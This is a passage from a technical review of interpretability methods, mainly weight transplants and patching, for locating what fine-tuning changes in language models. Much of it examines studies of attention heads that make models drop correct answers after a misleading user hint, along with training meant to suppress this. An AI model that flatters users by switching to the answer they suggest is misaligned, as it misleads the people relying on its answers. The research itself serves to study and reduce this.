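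On the capital-letters instruction, patching activations mostly picked out middle-layer heads, while patching weights mostly picked out early-layer neurons. Ablating a few of those heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the neurons store the change and the heads collect and pass on what the neurons write.

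To support this, they traced back from the 20 most important heads to the neurons whose weight changes would supply them. In the 3-billion-parameter model, an average of 35% of the traced neurons were also among those found by patching weights, with 54% for the best-matching head. The two methods aren't independent, which weakens this evidence. The tracing score is the part of a neuron's estimated effect on F that passes through the chosen head, so neurons with a large total effect will often score highly on both.

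Ranking neurons by changes to their read directions gave nearly the same list as ranking them by changes to all their weights, while ranking them by changes to their write directions did not. This result could reflect rewiring or new detectors, and the transplants can't distinguish the two. Sun and colleagues didn't compare what the neurons respond to in the base and fine-tuned models.

The results also depend on the choice of F. The test can't detect a change that affects only layers after the one where F is measured, so for the later layers Sun and colleagues used a score based on next-token probabilities instead. They chose the six instructions because the others in their test set didn't give a reliable direction.

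### Swapping weights at one word

A fine-tuned model can use new information when it processes a name, or only later when it has to answer. To distinguish these cases, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, choose which components use fine-tuned weights and which use base weights at each token of a single run.

They argue that patching the residual stream mixes old and new information, because it also replaces what earlier components wrote. Copying the base model's stream into the fine-tuned model at the last token of an early layer may erase a signal that determines where a head attends. At a late layer, it may erase facts that heads have already collected from earlier tokens. In both cases the behaviour disappears, even if the patched layer had added nothing. Swapping weights leaves the existing stream in place and changes only how the model processes it.

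Nief and colleagues fine-tuned four models on facts about invented films with real actors. They then named one actor, asked for a co-star, and checked whether the right name was among the five most likely next tokens. When they used the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token before the answer, accuracy nearly matched that of the fine-tuned model. Accuracy was close to zero when they used the fine-tuned weights everywhere except those two places.

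In some models and with some prompts, using the fine-tuned weights at either the name or the last token was enough. If they are enough at the name, the base weights can already read what the fine-tuned weights write there, as in the creation toy. If they are enough at the last token, they can retrieve the co-star from the base model's ordinary representation of the actor. That could involve new neurons or new connections to old ones, and swapping all the weights at one token doesn't show which.

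They also trained a model on texts in the same format but without the tested facts. By transplanting weights between this model and the one that had learned the facts, they separated knowledge of the format from knowledge of the films. At the last token, the MLPs in the final layers supplied the facts, while the changes to attention came mainly from learning the task. This kind of control is useful in any transplant where the fine-tuned model has also learned a new prompt format.

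The same approach could help with the refund codes in the help-desk example. If using the fine-tuned weights only at the code produces the right answer, those weights add a refund signal there that the base weights can use. If the fine-tuned weights produce the right answer only when used at the end of the question, the important change is in how the model uses the code later.

### Old heads that follow hints

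*Many Biases, One Circuit*, by Gupta and colleagues, uses weight transplants and most of the other tests described so far to examine whether post-training creates the heads that make a model give up a correct answer after a misleading hint. In some of its multiple-choice questions, the hint was a user's suggestion. In others, the prompt made it look as if the model had already chosen a wrong option, gave a fact about a wrong option that had no bearing on the question, or included a wrongly labelled example.

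Gupta and colleagues collected questions that an instruction-tuned model answered correctly without a hint, but switched to a wrong answer when a hint suggested it. On the hinted prompts, they replaced one attention head's output at a time, at the last prompt token, with that head's output on the same question without the hint. They ranked the heads by how many answers this corrected. Patching the top eight together corrected 92% of the changed answers in Llama 3.1 8B, 85% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 69% in Gemma 2 9B. Random sets of eight heads corrected at most 8%. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the top eight corrected only 44%, so the mechanism seems more spread out in that model.

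The heads weren't specific to one kind of hint. When Gupta and colleagues left one kind of hint out of the search, the heads they found still corrected 60 to 98% of the errors that kind caused in the two models tested.

Giving a tuned model the base model's query and output weights for these heads hardly changed its behaviour. Tulu 3, a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, followed the hint on 80% of the test prompts before the weights for six heads were copied and on 81 to 82% afterwards. Copying the key and value weights gave the same result.

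As a positive control, they copied fine-tuned weights into the base model and measured the results in chat format:

| Fine-tuned weights copied into the base model | Follows the hint | Correct without a hint |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 3% |
| MLPs of the first two layers | 57% | 22% |
| All of the first 12 layers | 90% | 72% |
| The fine-tuned model itself | 80% | 74% |

The control shows that copied weights can change how often a model follows hints. But it used larger transplants than the main test and copied weights in the opposite direction, so it doesn't show that the main test could have detected a modest contribution from the six heads.

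The control also suggests looking for the change in the early layers, since copying them was enough to produce it. But accuracy without a hint rose too, so copying these layers may have made the model better at answering multiple-choice questions in chat format, rather than more likely to follow hints in particular.

### The prompt format can reverse the result

Most of the base models could barely answer questions in chat format, so they had few correct answers to give up. Gupta and colleagues therefore also tested each model in plain text, using only questions that both the base and the tuned version answered correctly without a hint. The table shows how often each then switched to the suggested answer:

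| Model | Plain text, base | Plain text, tuned | Chat format, base | Chat format, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 69.9% | 62.4% | 0.0% | 62.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 24.8% | 7.8% | 20.5% | 14.8% |

In chat format, tuning seems to have created the weakness in several models, but in plain text it significantly reduced the weakness in four of the six. Only OLMo 2 became more likely to switch, and that increase wasn't significant when the researchers evaluated the generated text instead of the scores for the answer letters. Someone who tested only in chat format could easily have concluded that alignment training had built a new circuit.

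### What engages the heads

If the heads existed before fine-tuning, a small change might be enough to make a base model use them in chat format. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no hints. In three runs, the model followed the hint on 86 to 94% of the test prompts, compared with 80% for Tulu 3, which was trained on 939,000 examples. The eight heads found in Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama accounted for much of this hint-following. Patching them corrected 54 to 73% of the changed answers, while patching random sets of heads corrected at most 3%. Training on 200 coding examples had a similar effect on behaviour, though patching the eight heads corrected fewer of the changed answers.

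Eight turns of ordinary dialogue before the question were enough, without any training, to make the base model follow the hint on 69% of prompts instead of 22%. Patching six important heads corrected 53% of the errors that appeared in this setting, while patching random sets of six corrected at most 7%. This is stronger evidence that the mechanism already existed than the weight transplants provide, because a prompt can't add components to a model.

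The dialogue's format also affected the base model's answers. The model gave in to the hint on 46% of questions after the dialogue and on none after the same text without the chat roles, counting only questions it answered correctly with either version. This comparison covers only 41 items from 11 questions, and Gupta and colleagues hadn't planned it.

They also produced the behaviour by adding a single vector to the base model. They averaged the difference between the fine-tuned and base activations at layer 12 on questions without hints, then added it to the base model at the last token. The base model then followed the hint on 87% of new test items, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model and 18% for the base model with a random vector added. A vector calculated from other kinds of prompt had a similar direction (cosine 0.70), but with it the base model followed the hint on only 28%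 of items.

One explanation is that fine-tuning mainly teaches the model to treat a chat prompt as a multiple-choice question to answer. The old heads would then respond to hints as they already did in plain text. This would explain why training on unrelated examples is enough, and why the vector works best when it comes from multiple-choice questions.

### How reinforcement learning strengthens the effect

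Gupta and colleagues also compared models before and after the final reinforcement learning stage. The stage increased the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant. The increases were small. In the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, for example, hints raised the suggested answer's probability by an average of 4.5 to 7.5 percentage points more after the stage than before it, depending on the test.

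As described earlier, swapping attention patterns in six middle layers between the two stages carried over most of the difference in how the models respond to suggested answers. But the swap doesn't show which weights changed, because any earlier component could have altered what these layers attend to.

The result also failed a control that the researchers had set in advance. The middle layers had to have more than twice the effect of any comparison set, and these sets excluded both the middle layers and the layers containing the heads that attend to the suggested letter. In Tulu 3, random sets that included layer 17 moved 63 to 74% of the difference, about as much as the middle layers did. Layer 17 contains the head that contributes most to the final answer.

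They then tested 20 new random sets of six layers in each model, avoiding all the layers known to matter, and none moved as much as 30%. It is therefore unlikely that disturbing just any six layers would have worked. But they had noticed layer 17's role on the same test items, so new questions would be a better test. The evidence supports a change spread over several connected layers, rather than one confined to the six in the middle.

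Swapping the attention queries, keys and values separately showed that queries had the largest effect, moving 54 to 57% of the difference in OLMo 2 and 46 to 50% in Tulu 3. The main change may therefore be in which information the heads attend to. Adding one fixed vector to the queries in each of the six layers reproduced the whole query effect in Tulu 3, but less than half of it in OLMo 2.

### Which explanation fits

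The evidence best supports the view that fine-tuning engages existing heads by changing their inputs. Prompting engages the same heads without training, and restoring their original weights in a tuned model doesn't undo the behaviour. These results rule out fairly well that fine-tuning created the main heads, but they don't rule out that it created something earlier that feeds them.

Whether the heads' inputs came from rewiring or strengthening is harder to determine. The six middle layers already affected responses to hints in the base models. In the Llama base model, increasing these layers' attention to the hint from zero to four times its normal level raised the hint's effect from 5 to 23 percentage points. This makes strengthening plausible for the reinforcement learning stage. Testing for rewiring would require the path comparison described earlier.

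Gupta and colleagues limit their conclusion to the circuit they identified, because they copied only some of the weights. They list 13 preset rules that their results failed to meet, including one for the control in Tulu 3. Most tests used multiple-choice questions in English. In free-form answers, patching the circuit corrected 15.6% of changed answers in Gemma 2 2B and 7.1% in Llama 3.1 8B, barely more than patching random heads did. The circuit may therefore explain little of how models agree with users in ordinary conversation.

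### Training a model to ignore hints

The same researchers later used these heads to study a proposed remedy. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same way with and without a hint. They compared four methods, each of which matches either the model's answers, its activations, its attention patterns, or how often it gives the suggested answer.

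All four reduced the effect of the hint used in training, but the old heads still worked when the training failed to stop an error. Patching them corrected 60 to 91% of the remaining errors, compared with 65% in the original Llama and 82% in the original Gemma. Patching random heads corrected at most 12%. These results don't show what happens to the old heads on questions where the training succeeds.

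To find the change behind the successes, Gupta and colleagues copied attention weights from the trained models into the originals, one block of layers at a time. The table shows how much of the improvement each block reproduced in Gemma, whose hint-following heads are in layers 13 to 18. The second column gives the average depth of the changes to the heads' value and output weights, weighted by size:

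| What training matched | Average depth of weight changes | Layers 0–6 | Layers 7–12 | Layers 13–18 | Layers 19–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 19.9 | 49% | 71% | 29% | 3% |
| Activations | 16.9 | 49% | 51% | 38% | 2% |
| Attention patterns | 4.9 | 60% | 60% | 18% | 0% |

The weight differences alone would have been misleading. Training on answers changed these weights most in the late layers, but copying those layers reproduced almost none of the training's effect. The average depth also depends on the training settings. Roughly tripling the learning rate moved it from 10.0 to 16.9 for the method that matched activations.

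The percentages in each row add up to more than 100% partly because either of the first two blocks can stop many of the same errors. Another reason is that the percentages are based on changed answers, and a block may need to supply only part of the full change to flip an answer. The blocks before the heads were the most effective in Llama too. But after training on answers, Llama's layers above the heads reproduced 25% of the improvement, more than the 15% limit Gupta and colleagues had predicted. They couldn't run this test on the fourth method because it also changed the MLPs and the output matrix.

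These results are consistent with training suppressing the hint signal before it reaches the heads, rather than disabling the heads. Two other findings also support suppression. Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones, so training seems to have weakened the signal from hints in general rather than created a component that judges whether a hint is right. The remedy also worked much better when the hint came before the answer options, as it had in training, than when it came after them. If training had disabled the heads, the hint's position would probably have mattered less. This argument is weaker for the method that rewarded how often Llama gave the suggested answer, because that method was less sensitive to position.

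### When a transplant has no effect

A copied component still gets its inputs from the receiving model, so transplanting components one at a time can miss changes that work only together, as in the toy example where both parts are missing.

A tester can check this by running the component with each model's weights on each model's inputs, as in the table near the start of this section. If the component's output changes mainly with the input, the next step is to look at earlier components. If it changes mainly with the weights but the model's behaviour stays the same, later components may not use the new signal or may compensate for it.

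Rounding can also erase a small change. Many models store weights in the bf16 format, in which the next number above 1 is about 1.008. If LoRA training adds 0.002 to a weight of 1, the merged weight rounds back to 1. In the consistency training study, merging changed the results of 48 of 51 models by more than a preset tolerance. Researchers should therefore keep LoRA additions separate in higher precision, or check that merging doesn't change the model's behavior.

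When a transplant has no effect, the tester needs a positive control that copies weights in the same direction between the models and uses the same score. One option is to enlarge the transplant step by step, from the component to its layer and then to all the earlier layers. Copying every weight must reproduce the donor model, so the behaviour has to change at some point. If it changes only after the tester adds the earlier layers, the original transplant probably failed because the component depends on changes in those layers. If it changes only after almost all the weights are copied, the test was too insensitive to rule out a contribution from one component.
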